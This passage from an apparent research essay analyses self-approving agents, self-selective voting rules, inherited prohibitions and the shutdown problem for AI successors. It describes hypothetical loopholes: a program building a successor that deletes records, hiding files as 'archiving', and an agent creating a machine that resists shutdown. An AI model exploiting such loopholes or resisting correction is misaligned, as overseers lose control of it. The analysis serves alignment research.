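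When an agent can use lotteries, any plan that no alternative beats on every one of its utility functions also maximizes some weighted average of those functions. The contract with the die maximizes one third of John's utility plus two thirds of David's. This average gives mushroom 4/3 and the other toppings 7/3 each, so someone who saw only these trades could describe the pair with one utility function. But the weights depend on the plan, and the pair might settle on different weights if it expected different offers.

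Neither theorem directly establishes whether the agent would approve of a successor like itself. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and three possible plans. The first plan is worth 4 on the first function and 0 on the second, the second is worth 0 and 4, and the third is worth 3 on both. No plan beats another on both functions, so the agent permits all three. But a successor that picks one at random is worth only 7/3 on each function, so the agent would rather have a successor that always picks the third plan.

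The agent can solve this problem by telling its successor which plan to pick, much as agents with imprecise credences can coordinate their choices. A successor with the same gaps is then acceptable, and so is one that maximizes the average of the two functions, since it also picks the last plan. An agent with gaps can therefore pass the weak test, but it usually fails the strict test for having gaps unless its own standards give it a reason to keep them.

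Thornley's 2025 paper also shows that an agent with preference gaps between outcomes can have none between the choices it actually faces. A competent agent never completely rules out any time of shutdown, so all its real options involve the same possible shutdown times. Thornley's agent can compare such options, and under further conditions it acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

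### Groups that choose their own voting rule

John and David each have a veto, but most groups can act without everyone's agreement. In 2000, the economist Semih Koray asked which voting rules would choose themselves. In Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, voters care only about results, so they rank voting rules by the candidates those rules would elect. A rule is *self-selective* if it picks itself when applied to these rankings.

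The Borda count can fail this test. With five candidates, it gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second and so on. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, e and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Candidate b wins with 9 points to a's 8. Suppose also that the only rival rule is to let the first voter decide, which would elect a. The first two voters prefer a to b, so they prefer this dictatorship to the Borda count. With only two options, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote, so it selects the dictatorship over itself.

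Koray proved that, with at least three candidates, only dictatorships pass the test for all possible rankings and all finite menus of rules. The theorem covers rules that treat candidates alike and elect anyone whom every voter ranks first. A dictatorship passes because no other rule can give the dictator a better result than their own favorite.

Koray's result does not show that a group needs a single ranking before it can approve of its own procedure, because his test is much stricter than ours. It requires a rule to pick itself from every menu of rules. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters for whom the Borda count, plurality voting, a runoff and majority comparisons between pairs of candidates would elect four different people. The voters rank these four rules in the same order as the people they would elect, so each rule picks itself when used to choose among the four.

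Koray and Slinko also tried excluding inefficient rules, which can elect someone even when every voter prefers the same other candidate. Given a sufficiently varied set of the remaining rules, only dictatorship and one other kind of efficient rule pass. The other kind eliminates every candidate whom all voters like less than the same alternative, then elects whichever remaining candidate a chosen voter likes *least*.

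In a paper also called *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) use a more forgiving test, which favors the rule already in place. They consider groups that need s votes to change anything, including s itself. The threshold s is *self-stable* if, for every other threshold, fewer than s voters prefer it to s. In their model, voters don't yet know which reforms they will support, but those who are more likely to want reform prefer lower thresholds. Each voter has an ideal threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it in either direction.

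Suppose five voters have ideal thresholds of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

| Current threshold | A rival | Votes for the rival | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | The rival wins |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | The rival wins |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | The rival wins |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 survives |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 survives |

No other rival does better against 4 or 5, so both are self-stable. We can check this by counting how many voters prefer each rival, without giving the group a utility function of its own or knowing how strongly any voter feels.

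Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In Barberà and Jackson's example, five voters have ideal thresholds of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the threshold is 2, the last two voters can raise it to 3. The first three can then lower it back to 2. Thresholds of 1, 4 and 5 aren't self-stable either.

Such a group can become stable by using a different threshold for amendments. If ordinary decisions need two votes but changing that number needs three, the two voters who want a higher threshold can't get it. Barberà and Jackson prove that every group has some stable arrangement of this kind, such as majority rule with unanimous consent for amendments. When amendments are too easy, a threshold may not last, as happened in California. School bonds there needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority of voters could change this requirement, and in 2000 53.4 percent voted to lower it to 55 percent.

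The theorem does not cover votes on the amendment threshold itself. Barberà and Jackson mention that a group could have a further rule for changing that threshold, which would start another regress.

### Prohibitions and successors

An agent may also work under a fixed prohibition. Suppose an accounting program tries to save its company money but must never delete a record. It can write a successor with the same prohibition, which will save $100,000, or one without it, which will save $120,000 by deleting old records. Writing the second successor deletes nothing, so if the prohibition covers only the program's own deletions, the program will choose that one.

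The wording therefore matters.

| Prohibition | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Do not delete records | Building a program that deletes them |
| Do not build a program that deletes records | Building a program that builds another one to delete them |
| Keep the number of deleted records as low as possible | Deleting one record to stop someone else from deleting five |
| Do not delete records, and do not build or become an agent without this prohibition | Paying someone else's program to delete them |

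The last version of the prohibition carries over from each successor to the next because it refers to itself. This makes the program strictly self-approving with regard to the prohibition, while leaving it free to improve in other ways. The program also meets an informal test on Arbital, which counts an agent as stable in some respect if giving up that way of thinking seems unacceptable to it now. But its designers still have to decide what counts as building an agent and what counts as deleting a record. A successor might keep the same wording but move files to where nobody can read them and call this archiving.

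The self-referring clause works much like the shopping program's, so it doesn't show that the program has considered what its successors would do. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) suggest another approach to the shutdown problem, which is to give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over an AI system's other tasks. Similarly, a dictionary puts every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B, whatever letters follow.

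The accounting program could likewise compare successors first by the chance that they, or anything they build, will delete a record, and compare the money saved only to break ties. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent for a successor with the same priorities and 0.2 percent for one that ranks options only by money saved. The program would pick the first, however much money the second would save.

This program has complete preferences, but maximizing the expected value of a single utility function can't reproduce them. If the function assigned deletion any finite penalty, a large enough saving would outweigh a small increase in the risk of deletion. The program still judges its successors by what they would do, and it rejects a successor that would put money first if that successor is more likely to delete something. So an agent can have non-trivial, strict self-approval without an ordinary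 utility function.

Two successors almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the program would almost always choose between them on risk alone. It would give up any amount of money to reduce the risk from 0.1 percent to 0.0999 percent. Its designers could tell it to ignore risks below one in a million, but if each successor builds another, these risks could add up to about 0.1 percent after a thousand successors.

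The same difficulty affects proposals for AI systems that accept correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, including that people must remain able to correct or shut down a system as it evolves. Thornley has the narrower goal of getting an agent to allow its own shutdown. An agent built to his design that wants paperclips might build a second paperclip-making machine that resists shutdown. The second machine would increase the number of paperclips whether the first agent was shut down early or late. To prevent this, designers would have to extend the agent's neutrality about its own shutdown to the shutdown of anything it builds. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make AI systems considerably less capable.

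### What an agent loses without a utility function

An agent that only sorts successors into permitted and forbidden can't tell a slight improvement from an enormous one, so it can't decide how much an upgrade is worth.

Even a complete ranking isn't enough to tell an agent which risks to take. Suppose an agent ranks successor C above B and B above A. It can have B for certain, or try a new design that is equally likely to turn out like A or like C. If A, B and C are worth 6, 9 and 10, the new design is worth 8 on average and the agent should choose B. If they are worth 6, 7 and 10, it should try the new design. The ranking is the same in both cases. Agents that build successors cleverer than themselves will often face choices like this, because they can't be sure how a new design will turn out.

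An agent with several utility functions can make some of these choices. It can accept a contract that gives John and David another 0.25 each, but it can't decide about one that would give John 10 more and leave David with 1 less. The five voters have even less basis for deciding. If their threshold is 5, it stays at 5 even though four of them would prefer 4, no matter how much those four would gain.
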